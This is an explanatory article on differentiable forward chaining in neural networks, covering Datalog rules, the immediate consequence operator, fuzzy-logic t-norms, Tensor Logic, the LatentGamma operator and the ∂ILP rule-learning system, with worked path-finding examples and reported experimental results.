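# Differentiable forward chaining in neural networks, and whether built-in logic helps them generalise

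## Forward chaining, first-order rules and the idea of an inductive bias

Forward chaining is a method of automated deduction. It starts from known facts, applies if-then rules to them, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In classical systems, people write the rules. In differentiable forward chaining, a neural network imitates the procedure with smooth arithmetic in place of true-or-false tests, so gradient descent (the usual way of training a network, by many small adjustments to its numerical weights) can find the rules from examples. Researchers hope that a network that applies rules will still give right answers on problems larger or longer than any in its training data, and that people will be able to read the rules it has learned. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have no such rules built in, so they are the natural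 comparison.

### Facts, rules and Datalog

The rules belong to a small fragment of first-order logic. A predicate names a property or a relation, and its arity is the number of arguments it takes. In edge(X,Y), which means "an arrow leads from X to Y", the predicate edge has arity two. Arguments are either constants, which name particular objects and start with a lower-case letter, or variables, which stand for any object and start with a capital. A predicate together with its arguments is an atom. An atom is ground if all its arguments are constants, as in edge(a,b), and a ground atom is either true or false.

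A Horn clause, or rule, has one head atom to the left of an arrow and a list of body atoms to the right. Two such rules define what it is for a path to exist in a graph:

```
path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y)
```

The comma means "and", and the arrow reads from right to left, so the head is true if every body atom is true. The upper rule is the base rule, which makes every edge a path. The lower rule is the recursive rule, which adds an edge to the front of an existing path. Both are lifted rules, meaning that they contain variables and no constants. Replacing a lifted rule's variables with constants gives its ground instances, such as path(a,c) ← edge(a,b), path(b,c).

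Datalog is the language of Horn clauses without function symbols. A function symbol such as "successor of" would let a program build new objects without end, starting with 0, then the successor of 0, then the successor of that. A Datalog program has only the constants it starts with. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) adds a safety condition that every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body. Together, the two restrictions keep the set of derivable facts finite. With n constants, a predicate of arity r has nʳ ground atoms, so four constants and the two binary predicates edge and path give 16 + 16 = 32.

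### The immediate consequence operator

One round of forward chaining is a function from sets of facts to sets of facts. Let R be the rules and S a set of ground atoms that count as true. The immediate consequence operator, in the form that Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, give it, is

T(S) = S ∪ { h : some ground instance h ← b₁, …, bₘ of a rule in R has all of b₁, …, bₘ in S }

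For a set S of ground atoms, T(S) contains every atom in S, plus the head of every ground rule instance whose body atoms are all in S. Forward chaining computes T(S), then T(T(S)), and so on.

In Datalog, forward chaining must stop, because the operator T never removes an atom and has only finitely many to add. Some round therefore adds nothing, and the set S at that point is a fixed point, meaning T(S) = S. With M ground atoms, this takes at most M rounds, a classical bound that Mejri (2026) restates in *Differentiable Horn Programs*. S is also the least fixed point that contains the starting facts. If F is any fixed point that contains them, then everything the first round derives from them lies in T(F), which equals F, because adding input facts never removes a conclusion. The same argument applies to every later round, so F contains everything that forward chaining derives.

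Take a graph with four objects and the edges a→b, b→c and c→d. The rounds go as follows.

| Round | New facts | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | edge(a,b), edge(b,c), edge(c,d) | given |
| 1 | path(a,b), path(b,c), path(c,d) | base rule, once per edge |
| 2 | path(a,c), path(b,d) | recursive rule: edge(a,b) with path(b,c); edge(b,c) with path(c,d) |
| 3 | path(a,d) | recursive rule: edge(a,b) with path(b,d) |
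| 4 | none | fixed point |

The result has nine facts (three edges and six paths). It is the least fixed point, but not the only one. If we add path(d,a), the recursive rule produces path(c,a), path(b,a) and path(a,a), and then nothing more. This larger set is also a fixed point, but only because the operator never removes an atom. No edge leaves d, so no rule could have derived path(d,a), and the other three extra facts all depend on it. The least fixed point leaves out all four. Ceri and colleagues state the general theorem that a program's least fixed point contains exactly the program's logical consequences.

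Mejri calls the number of rounds a problem needs its derivation depth, which is three here. Depth depends on both the rules and the graph. If the recursive rule is replaced with path(X,Y) ← path(X,Z), path(Z,Y), which joins two paths end to end, the longest path found can double each round. A chain of eight edges then takes four rounds instead of eight, though the final set of facts is the same.

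### Working backwards from the question

Backward chaining starts from the statement to be proved. To prove path(a,d), the base rule would need edge(a,d), which is not a fact. The recursive rule needs some Z with edge(a,Z) and path(Z,d). The only edge out of a leads to b, so the search must next prove path(b,d) and then, in the same way, path(c,d), which the base rule proves from edge(c,d). The search never tries to prove path(a,b), path(b,c) or path(a,c), all of which forward chaining derives regardless of the question. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work when the database is large and there is only one question.

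Backward chaining requires a search, and the search can go wrong. Prolog chains backwards and tries rules in the order they were written. Ceri and colleagues show that reordering a program's rules and body atoms can send Prolog into infinite recursion. In the path program, this happens if the recursive rule comes first and its body begins with the path atom. To prove path(a,d), Prolog then looks for a Z with path(Z,d), and to prove that it looks for another, without end. Forward chaining does not depend on the order of rules or atoms. *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, by Apt and van Emden, characterises the successful backward proofs by the same least fixed point, so the two directions agree on what is provable in principle.

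Forward chaining is convenient for a neural network because every round applies the same function to the same fixed list of atoms. Backward chaining instead builds a tree whose shape depends on the question. It can still be made differentiable, and Evans and Grefenstette describe a system that Rocktäschel and Riedel built in 2016 to do this.

### Inductive bias

So far the rules were given, but a learner might have to find them from a single training example. If that example is the graph above, it contains three edges and, for each of the 16 ordered pairs of objects, whether a path exists. The two path rules fit this example perfectly, and so does a table with 16 entries, six of them "yes". If we then add an object e and an edge d→e, the rules yield path(a,e), but the table has no entry for e. Nothing in the training example favours the rules over the table, so whatever makes a learner choose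 one of them must come from the learner.

In *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025) follow the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and formally define a learning algorithm's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions B such that B, the training data D and a new input x together logically imply the algorithm's prediction for x. On this view, a prediction about an unseen case is a deduction that uses B as an unstated premise.

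Much of a neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia et al., 2018) uses "relational inductive bias" loosely for any bias that constrains how entities relate and interact in learning. A logical inductive bias is a more specific kind, a built-in preference for functions that behave like the repeated application of lifted rules. The term comes from *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias* (Chen, 2023), which matches each layer of a network to one round of forward chaining.

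A bias can also be wrong. If arrows out of *a* worked differently from all the others, no rule without constants could express this, and the table would do better.

### Three ways to leave the training data behind

"Generalisation" covers several abilities, and a network can have one without the others. The four-object graph is enough to separate them.

Size generalisation means answering correctly on problems with more objects than any in training. For example, a model might be trained on the chain a→b→c→d and tested on eight separate copies of it. The number of objects rises from 4 to 32 and the number of possible path atoms from 16 to 1,024, but the longest path still has three edges, so three rounds of forward chaining are still enough.

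Depth generalisation means answering correctly on problems that need more deduction steps than those in training. We can isolate it by keeping the four objects and training only on graphs whose longest path has two edges, such as a→b→c with d unconnected. We then test on the full chain, where path(a,d) appears only in round 3. In practice size and depth tend to grow together, because the obvious way to lengthen a chain is to add objects. Evans and Grefenstette report this pattern in neural program-learning systems of the mid-2010s, where networks that learned to add numbers of length 10 might still cope with length 20, but got much worse at length 100. A longer sum has more digits and a longer run of possible carries, so the result alone does not show whether size or depth caused the failure.

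Compositional generalisation means answering correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose one training graph has the edges a→b and b→c, another has c→b and b→d, and the test graph has a→b and b→d. Both test edges occurred in training, the number of objects is the same and two rounds are still enough, but the pair of edges is new, and so is the conclusion path(a,d). Battaglia and colleagues use the term combinatorial generalisation, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains as the capacity to build new inferences and behaviours from known elements.

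In exact logic, the two path rules pass all of these tests if the system runs enough rounds, because they contain no object names, object counts or round counts. A system that always stops after three rounds cannot use these rules to derive a path of four edges, even if it has learned them perfectly.

### The transformer

A standard transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than on predicates and rules. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token. The example graph would enter as text, "edge a b, edge b c, edge c d". In each layer, self-attention gives token i a new vector hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, a weighted average of vectors vⱼ that the layer computes from the tokens. To find the weights, the layer takes the dot product of a "query" vector from token i with a "key" vector from each token j, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key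 vector, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. Mijangos and colleagues prove that this amounts to assuming that every token relates to every other, as in a fully connected graph. Models that generate text add a mask, so that each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats these steps with its own learned weights. The designers fix the number of layers before training. If each layer carried out one round of forward chaining, a twelve-layer model could do at most twelve rounds, and it would have to learn the same rule separately in each layer.

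### From propositional networks to lifted rules

The worry that neural networks lack something logical is much older than the transformer. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a commentary on a paper by Paul Smolensky, John McCarthy (1987) complained that the networks of the time had a "unary or even propositional fixation". His example was a 1986 network that recognised kinds of room from features such as whether the room contains a stove. Each feature is a property of one room. McCarthy pointed out that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, which no list of one room's properties can express. Handling it might require an entirely different network that reuses nothing from the old one.

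"Propositional" here means that each fact is a single unit with no internal structure. A propositional system has one unit for path(a,b) and another for path(b,c), and these are as unrelated as units for "it is raining" and "today is Tuesday". Only the person who labelled the units can see that both facts contain the predicate path and the object b.

Within that limit, networks could do forward chaining exactly. *Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) describes a construction that Hölldobler and Kalinke gave in 1994. The network has one hidden unit for each propositional rule, which is active exactly when the rule's body holds, and its outputs feed back into its inputs so that it can run for repeated rounds. The path program fits this construction once its rules are grounded. With four objects, there are 16 instances of the base rule and 64 of the recursive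 rule, so the network needs 80 hidden units. A fifth object raises the number to 150, and a network that had learned its connections from data on four objects would have no learned connections for the 70 new units.

Programs with function symbols are harder, because they can have infinitely many ground atoms and a network has finitely many units. In 1999, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr addressed this by numbering the ground atoms and encoding a set of facts as a single real number, the sum of 4⁻ᵏ for each atom k in the set. Atoms 1 and 3 together become 1/4 + 1/64, or 0.101 in base 4, so each digit shows whether the corresponding atom is true. The consequence operator then becomes a function on real numbers. For acyclic programs this function is continuous, so by a standard theorem a three-layer network can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Feeding the network's output back to its input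 makes it recurrent, and it then approximates the fixed point.

Acyclicity is a strong condition because it requires that every ground atom can be given a level, a natural number, so that in every ground instance of a rule the head has a higher level than each body atom. The path program fails, since path(a,b) ← edge(a,a), path(a,b) is one of its ground instances and path(a,b) cannot have a higher level than itself. The theorem also proves only that a network exists, not how to construct it for a given program, and the encoding, as Evans and Grefenstette note, requires numbers of unlimited precision. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, likewise say that networks compute the operators of propositional programs but only approximate those of first-order programs.

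In a 2008 journal paper, Bader and colleagues turned the idea into a network that could be built. They spread the encoding over a vector of several numbers, choose a finite list of important atoms, and add one hidden unit for every possible subset of that list. Each input has one winning unit, whose outgoing weights hold the encoded consequences of its subset. The network is therefore a lookup table that doubles in size with each added atom. For the 32 ground atoms of the path example, it would need 2³², or about 4.3 billion, units. Their training method avoids building the full table by starting with one unit and adding more where errors accumulate. On a small program that defines even and odd numbers, the trained network settled close to the correct fixed point within six steps from each of five random starting points. In another run, they deleted a third of the hidden units partway through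 training, and the network recovered.

Bader and colleagues concluded that the propositional fixation "can be overcome". Evans and Grefenstette disagree, and apply McCarthy's phrase to this very network, because each hidden unit stands for one particular set of ground atoms. They seem to be right as far as generalisation is concerned. Although the examples came from a first-order program, the network processes an unfamiliar set of facts using the unit whose stored set is nearest in the encoding. It does not transfer what it learned about one object to another object governed by the same rule. Bader and colleagues themselves left extracting first-order rules from the trained weights as an open problem.

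Propositional designs are still being developed and can be very accurate. Mejri gives a formula for the weights of a differentiable operator that matched forward chaining exactly in all 2,000 test cases, on programs of up to 504 atoms. But the operator has a weight for each pair of rule and atom, so every new object still requires new atoms, ground rules and weights.

Lifted rules remove that dependence. In ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette's own system, each weight belongs to a general rule, which the network applies to every pair of objects at once. The number of weights therefore depends on the number of candidate rules, not the number of objects. A rule the network learned from a, b, c and d also applies to e without further training.

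## Making one deduction step differentiable

Gradient descent adjusts each weight using a derivative, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The immediate consequence operator has no useful derivatives. A rule either fires or doesn't, so a slight change to an input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the derivative is zero. The usual fix is to replace each logical part of the operator with a function on numbers between 0 and 1 that agrees with ordinary logic at 0 and 1 and changes gradually in between.

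In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe other ways to train a network alongside a logical system. These methods leave an ordinary solver unchanged, run it on several slightly altered inputs, and estimate a gradient from the differences between its answers. Differentiable forward chaining takes a more direct approach, making the deduction itself smooth.

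### Truth values between 0 and 1

A valuation replaces the set of known facts. It is a list with one number between 0 and 1 for every ground atom, so the four-object graph needs 32 numbers. Initially, the given facts have the value 1 and all other atoms have 0. Each round of deduction turns one valuation into the next. Evans and Grefenstette interpret the numbers as probabilities rather than degrees of truth, though the arithmetic is not always consistent with that interpretation.

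Values strictly between 0 and 1 can arise because the facts are uncertain, for example when a network reads them from images, as in the SoftReason system described later. They can also arise because the rules are uncertain, since a partly trained network gives some weight to many candidate rules at once.

### AND

A t-norm extends AND to these numbers. It must be commutative and associative, so that the order and grouping of the body atoms do not matter. Raising an input must never lower the output, and combining any x with 1 must give x. All t-norms therefore match the usual truth table for AND at 0 and 1, and can differ only in between. Three t-norms are common.

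| T-norm | x AND y | Derivative with respect to x | Where the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | y | for x if y = 0; for both only if x = y = 0 |
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(x, y) | 1 if x < y, 0 if x > y | always for the larger input |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 1 if x + y > 1, 0 if x + y < 1 | for both inputs if x + y < 1 |

If x = 0.4 and y = 0.5, the minimum is 0.4 and only x receives a gradient. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) call this property "single-passing" in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The network has to compute every input but learns from only one, and a tiny change can switch which one. In one of their tests, on the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", gradient descent with minimum and maximum found a best solution from only 88.8% of random starting points.

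The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0 for the same inputs, and it stays at 0 if either input changes slightly. It is flat on half of all input pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that with n inputs, it has a nonzero gradient on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, or one in 120 for a rule with five body atoms.

The product is 0.2, with derivatives of 0.5 and 0.4, so training can adjust both inputs. This is why Evans and Grefenstette chose it, and their experiments with all three support the choice. One weakness is that when both inputs are close to 0, both derivatives are tiny, even though the conjunction is almost completely false.

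The choice also affects what the numbers mean. Suppose edge(a,b) and edge(b,c) each hold with probability 0.9. If they are independent, both hold with probability 0.81, the product. If they are always right or wrong together, the probability is 0.9, the minimum. If they are never wrong together, their error probabilities add up to 0.2 and the probability is 0.8, as in the Łukasiewicz t-norm. So the product gives a true probability only under independence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that many real applications violate this assumption. Deduction itself also creates dependence, since two paths through the same edge both fail if that edge is wrong.

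### "There exists", and joining old facts to new

In path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y), the variable Z occurs only in the body, so the rule yields path(X,Y) if substituting at least one object for Z makes both body atoms true. With n objects, this is an OR over n candidates. The t-norm gives each candidate a value cᵢ, and another function combines these values into one.

| Function | Formula | Derivative with respect to cᵢ | Where the gradient vanishes |
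|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(c₁, …, cₙ) | 1 for the largest, 0 for the rest | for all but the largest |
| Sum | c₁ + … + cₙ | 1 | nowhere, but the result can exceed 1 |
| Bounded sum | min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ) | 1 if the sum is below 1, otherwise 0 | for all, once the sum passes 1 |
| Probabilistic sum | 1 − (1−c₁)…(1−cₙ) | the product of (1 − cⱼ) over every other j | for cᵢ, if some other candidate is at 1 |

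Evans and Grefenstette use the maximum, which strengthens only the most promising candidate. Guimarães and Santos Costa (2021) use the plain sum, with the product for AND, in *NeuralLog*, a logic language that compiles to neural networks. They acknowledge that the network may not match the meaning of the logic program exactly. With a plain sum, an atom with three proofs can score 3.

Finally, each atom's old value x, from earlier rounds, must be combined with its newly derived value y. Exact forward chaining takes the union of the old and new facts. Evans and Grefenstette first tried max(x, y), but found that it harmed gradient flow, since only the larger value receives a gradient. They settled on the probabilistic sum x + y − xy. Its derivative is 1 − y with respect to x and 1 − x with respect to y, so each value receives a gradient until the other reaches 1.

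### A rule as a matrix product

Evans and Grefenstette work through an example with the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y) and two objects, a and b. They set p(a,a) = 1, p(a,b) = 0.9, q(a,a) = 0.1, q(b,a) = 0.2 and q(b,b) = 0.8, with all other atoms at 0. For r(a,a), choosing Z = a gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and choosing Z = b gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so its value is the maximum, 0.18. Their program uses ordinary non-differentiable code to list the relevant pairs of atoms before training, so training involves only looking up values, multiplying them and taking maxima.

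If we use the sum instead of the maximum, the whole calculation is one matrix product. Rows stand for the first argument and columns for the second:

```
      P                 Q                  PQ
      a    b            a    b             a     b
a   1.0  0.9        a  0.1  0.0        a  0.28  0.72
b   0.0  0.0        b  0.2  0.8        b  0.00  0.00
```

The entry for r(X,Y) is Σ_Z P[X,Z]·Q[Z,Y]. The multiplication is the AND, and the sum over Z is the "there exists". If P and Q contain only zeros and ones, each entry of PQ counts the objects that work as Z. A threshold then turns the count into a truth value, R = H(PQ), where H(x) is 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise. One full round of the path program, with the edges in a matrix E, is

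Path_new = H(Path + E + E·Path)

This is exact deduction with ordinary matrix arithmetic, but H is flat on both sides of its jump, so the derivative is zero again. A network can learn through this step only if we soften H or leave it out.

### Tensor Logic

*Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) builds a programming language on this identity. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, so a predicate with r arguments becomes a tensor with r indices. Every statement in the language is a tensor equation. The right-hand side multiplies tensors that share indices, sums over every index that does not appear on the left (Einstein summation), and may apply a function such as H to each entry of the result.

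A tensor equation is a Datalog rule if its entries are zeros and ones and its function is H, and a neural network layer if the entries are real numbers and the function is a different one. Domingos writes out a transformer in about a dozen such equations. Leaving aside the final function, the derivative of the left side with respect to one tensor on the right is the product of the other tensors there, so the gradient of a program is also a program in the language. The link between logic and tensor operations is older than the language. *A tensorized logic programming language for large-scale data* (2019) describes T-PRISM, which already interprets conjunction as Einstein summation and disjunction as addition.

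In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran the recursive rule on a family tree from the Bible, with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent-child links. After 74 rounds of multiplying and thresholding, they had 33,945 ancestor pairs. They checked that the result contained every parent link, that another round added nothing and that nobody was their own ancestor. The run took 163 seconds on a large graphics processor, which is a long time for a tree of this size. A full matrix for 1,972 people has about 3.9 million entries, and fewer than one in a hundred were true at the end. The experiment involved no learning, since the rules and facts were exact from the start.

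To add learning, Domingos replaces each object's own row and column with a vector of numbers, its embedding. He stores a relation as a matrix M = Σ eₓe_yᵀ, with one term for each fact that relates x to y. To check whether the relation holds between a and b, the program computes eₐᵀMe_b, which is close to 1 for stored facts and close to 0 for others, provided that different objects have nearly perpendicular unit vectors. If training gives two objects similar vectors, the program partly applies facts about one to the other. Domingos controls this with a temperature T in the function σ(x, T) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), which approaches a step as T falls to 0. He describes reasoning at T = 0 as purely deductive.

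Low temperature gives exact deduction only if the objects' vectors are perpendicular or the step's threshold is above 0. With the threshold at x = 0, setting T = 0 turns any positive overlap between two objects, however slight, into a full 1. Rocha and colleagues likewise require near-perpendicular embeddings for exact deduction. They also limit it to Datalog over a fixed list of objects, because the existing tensors have no index for a new object. At temperatures above zero, the results depend partly on similarity between objects and are approximate. On a knowledge graph of 14,541 entities, Shah and Zadrozny removed some direct links from the training data and tried to recover them by multiplying two relation matrices. Their mean reciprocal rank was 0.33, where 1 means that the right answer always comes first.

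### What happens over many rounds

The replacements give the same results as logic when their inputs are 0 or 1, so errors come from the values in between, and these errors compound with repeated deduction. Suppose every edge in a chain has the value 0.9 and, for now, we combine old and new values by taking their maximum. The path from one end to the other then scores as follows.

| Edges in the chain | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
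|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Multiplying ten edge values of 0.9 gives about 0.35, which is the right probability if each edge independently has a one-in-ten chance of being absent. But if the edges are all certain and 0.9 is just as close to 1 as the network got, a true conclusion has dropped well below one half. Using fewer rounds would not help, because the rule that joins two paths end to end covers ten edges in five rounds but still multiplies the same ten values.

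The gradient shrinks along with the score. Under the product, the derivative of the ten-edge score with respect to one edge is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and for fifty edges it is about 0.006. Early in training, when edges are nearer 0.5, the derivative for ten edges is about 0.002. Under Łukasiewicz, with edges at 0.9, the gradient is zero for chains of more than ten edges.

Taking logarithms fixes the product's gradient but not its score. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so its derivative with respect to an edge of value x is 1/x, whatever the values of the other edges. Logarithms also keep long products from becoming too small for a computer to store, and *logLTN* (2023) develops a version of fuzzy logic entirely in this form. But 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, and *sLTN* (2026) prescribes extra stabilisation near the boundary for this kind of exploding gradient. Logarithms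 also combine badly with sums, as van Krieken and colleagues note, and forward chaining with a probabilistic sum needs sums in every round.

The probabilistic sum causes an error in the opposite direction. Forward chaining applies every rule in every round, so a rule that derives an atom at 0.5 derives it at 0.5 again in the next round, from the same facts. The sum then raises the atom's value to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 in the second round and to 0.875 in the third. An atom derived at v in each of t rounds reaches 1 − (1 − v)ᵗ, which counts one piece of evidence as if it were t independent pieces. An atom whose value should be 0.05 passes 0.5 in round 14.

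Both errors affect the ten-edge chain. With the product for AND and the probabilistic sum for joining, the end-to-end path scores 0.35 in round ten, when the rules first reach it. One more round raises the score to 0.87, because the system has meanwhile been counting the evidence for every shorter path twice. The answer then depends heavily on when the system stops. Joining by the maximum avoids the double counting, since max(0.5, 0.5) is still 0.5, but it harms the gradient, which led Evans and Grefenstette to abandon it.

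### LatentGamma: exact for a limited time

Pushing the values back towards 0 or 1 after every round would remove both errors. LatentGamma, the operator Mejri published in September 2026, does this with steep sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions of the form σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It works on propositional rules, and each round has five stages.

1. Body matching. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1 for every atom. The operator multiplies the atoms' values by these weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and applies a steep sigmoid. For a rule with k body atoms the threshold is k − ½, which the sum passes only if all k atoms are true or nearly so.
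2. Head routing. A softmax over all atoms sends almost the whole of the rule's output to its head.
3. Firing. The operator multiplies the match by the routing weight, a confidence of 0.95 and a fixed scale of 5. A satisfied rule then contributes about 4.7 to its head, and an unsatisfied one at most about 0.03.
4. Aggregation and gating. For each atom the operator adds up the contributions of all rules and subtracts a second threshold, which leaves a number φ. It then computes y = σ(φ)·σ(5φ), which is large if some rule fired and tiny if none did.
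5. Update. The atom's value s becomes s + (1 − s)y, so it can never fall or exceed 1.

Body matching and the Łukasiewicz t-norm both add their inputs and subtract a threshold, but body matching uses a sigmoid, which is never completely flat. Two body atoms at 0.9 give a match of about 0.95, whereas multiplying them would give 0.81.

Mejri writes down the weights directly for any propositional Horn program. A body weight is σ(10), almost 1, if the atom is in the rule's body, and σ(−10), almost 0, otherwise. The softmax score is 20 for the rule's head and 0 for everything else. The second threshold is halfway between an atom's total when one of its rules fires and its total when none does. It is higher for atoms that no rule can conclude.

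In the four-object path program, path(a,c) is the head of five ground rules. Once edge(a,b) and path(b,c) are true, one of the five fires and y is about 0.92, so the value of path(a,c) rises from 0 to 0.92. A round later it reaches 0.99. For path(d,a), which nothing in the graph supports, y is less than one millionth.

The value is not zero, however, because a sigmoid is always positive. The update in stage 5 is the probabilistic sum in another notation, and it adds this small leak every round. With a leak of c per round, the value after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ, which passes one half after about 0.69/c rounds. If the operator runs indefinitely, it generally drives the value of every atom to 1, whether the atom is true or false.

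Mejri's theorem therefore guarantees correct results only within a limited range of rounds. The range begins after as many rounds as the problem's derivation depth, and throughout it the atoms with values above one half are exactly those that forward chaining derives. By Mejri's formula, the range lasts for more than 300,000 rounds if no atom is the head of more than ten rules, but may last for only about 99 if some atom is the head of a hundred. The real limit is probably somewhat lower than the formula gives, because a false atom whose value has risen close to one half begins to count towards the bodies of other rules and speeds up their leaks.

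The fixed constants require a program to have at most 100 rules per head and at most about 5,500/k atoms, where k is the length of the longest body. The path program meets these limits with up to 37 objects, and Mejri gives rescaled constants for larger programs. A gate that is exactly zero for negative inputs would close the leak and remove the time limit, but Mejri decided against it because its derivatives vanish at the boundary, which would hinder training.

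Mejri's 2,000 error-free test cases were far inside the window because none needed more than 32 rounds. They came from four programs, with 500 random sets of starting facts for each. The smallest program was a single chain of 33 atoms and 32 rules, and the largest had eight linked domains, 504 atoms and 648 rules. Mejri then added random noise to the scores behind the body weights, which are 10 or −10 in the exact solution. With a standard deviation of 2, all four programs remained perfect. At 2.5, the smallest was still perfect, but accuracy on the largest fell to 18%. The largest program has more than 300,000 such scores, and a change of sign in one of them can add an atom to a rule's body or remove one.

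The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that a network would learn them. Mejri computed the weights from rules that were already known. When Mejri trained the operator by gradient descent instead, its weights ended up far from the exact ones, and its body weights did not match the bodies of the true rules. Its accuracy on unfamiliar data could still be substantial, so it represented the program in some other way, and nobody could read the rules directly from its weights.

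First-order rules also need grounding before LatentGamma can use them. Even with only four objects, the path program then requires 2,560 body weights. The matrix version needs only one equation, however many objects there are.

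## Learning which rules to use: differentiable inductive logic programming

Nobody could read the weights of Mejri's trained operator as rules. An older system, ∂ILP, avoids this by listing readable rules in advance, so training only has to choose among them. Evans and Grefenstette built it at DeepMind for inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that looks for logical rules to explain examples. An ILP problem consists of background facts, positive examples that the rules must derive from those facts, and negative examples that they must not derive.

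One of their worked examples is the path problem on four objects, with different predicate names. The three edges are the background facts, the six true path atoms are the positive examples, and the other ten path atoms are the negative examples.

### Writing out every candidate rule

The user first supplies a program template, which specifies the extra predicates the system may invent, the number of rounds of forward chaining, and two rule templates for each predicate that needs a definition. Each rule template has two settings: how many variables may occur in the body but not the head, and whether the body may use predicates defined by rules, such as path, or only those defined by background facts, such as edge.

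For path, the first template allows no extra variables and only edge in the body. ∂ILP generates every rule that fits this template. All its rules have exactly two body atoms, so the base rule appears with its atom repeated, as path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y), edge(X,Y). The variables X and Y allow four body atoms, which make ten unordered pairs. Two pairs contain only one variable, which breaks Datalog's safety condition, so eight candidates remain.

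The second template allows one extra variable, Z, and requires path to appear in the body. After the program discards unsafe rules, duplicates, and circular rules whose head also occurs in their body, 58 candidates remain, including the familiar recursive rule.

A definition of path takes one rule from each list, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions, and ∂ILP has a trainable weight for each. Evans and Grefenstette first tried giving each rule its own weight, which needs only 66 weights. But this smaller model had to merge the conclusions of two rules for the same predicate by taking their maximum, which loses information, and on harder tasks it got stuck in poor solutions.

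### One round of inference and one step of training

∂ILP refers to each ground atom by a number in the list of supporting pairs it prepares before training. For the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y) with objects a and b, the p atoms get numbers 1 to 4, the q atoms 5 to 8 and the r atoms 9 to 12, each in the order (a,a), (a,b), (b,a), (b,b). Number 0 is a dummy atom that is always false and fills unused places in the list. The following calculation uses the values from the matrix example.

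| Conclusion | Supporting pairs | Their values | Products | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(a,a) | (1,5), (2,7) | 1.0 and 0.1; 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r(a,b) | (1,6), (2,8) | 1.0 and 0; 0.9 and 0.8 | 0, 0.72 | 0.72 |
| r(b,a) | (3,5), (4,7) | 0 and 0.1; 0 and 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| r(b,b) | (3,6), (4,8) | 0 and 0; 0 and 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the row for r(a,b), the pair (1,6) refers to p(a,a) and q(a,b), where Z = a, and the pair (2,8) refers to p(a,b) and q(b,b), where Z = b. This list of numbers, called the index tensor, doesn't change during training.

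∂ILP runs this calculation for both rules of every candidate pair and keeps the larger result for each atom. Write cⱼₖ for the valuation that comes from the j-th rule of the first list together with the k-th rule of the second. The new conclusions of the round are a weighted average over all pairs:

b = Σⱼₖ sⱼₖ cⱼₖ, where sⱼₖ = exp(Wⱼₖ) / Σ exp(W)

The numbers s are the softmax of the weights W. The probabilistic sum then combines b with the old valuation to give the valuation for the next round. After T rounds, the program looks up the value p of a training atom, whose label λ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The cross-entropy loss is −[λ log p + (1 − λ) log(1 − p)], which is near zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. Training changes only W, using the gradient of this loss backpropagated through all T rounds.

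Suppose all 464 weights for the path problem start out equal. In round 1 no path atom is true yet, so the 58 recursive candidates derive nothing. Of the eight base candidates, only the correct rule and its reversal, path(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X), derive anything from this graph. Each belongs to an eighth of the pairs, so path(a,b) and path(b,a) both get the value 0.125. But path(a,b) is a positive example and path(b,a) is a negative one, so gradient descent on the loss for these atoms raises the weights of pairs with the correct base rule relative to those with the reversed one. In later rounds the recursive candidates can use path atoms already derived, and the loss can start to separate these candidates too.

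### Twenty tasks, two hundred starts each

Evans and Grefenstette tried the system on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They ran each task 200 times with different random initial weights and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on unseen data was below 0.0001. The system solved eleven tasks in every run and another four in more than 90% of runs. Its success rate on the remaining five ranged from 10% to 70%.

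One of the tasks with a perfect record was to find the nodes of a graph that lie on a cycle. ∂ILP was trained on two small graphs and tested on a third. It invented a predicate meaning that there is a path from one node to another, and learned the rule that X lies on a cycle if there is a path from X to X.

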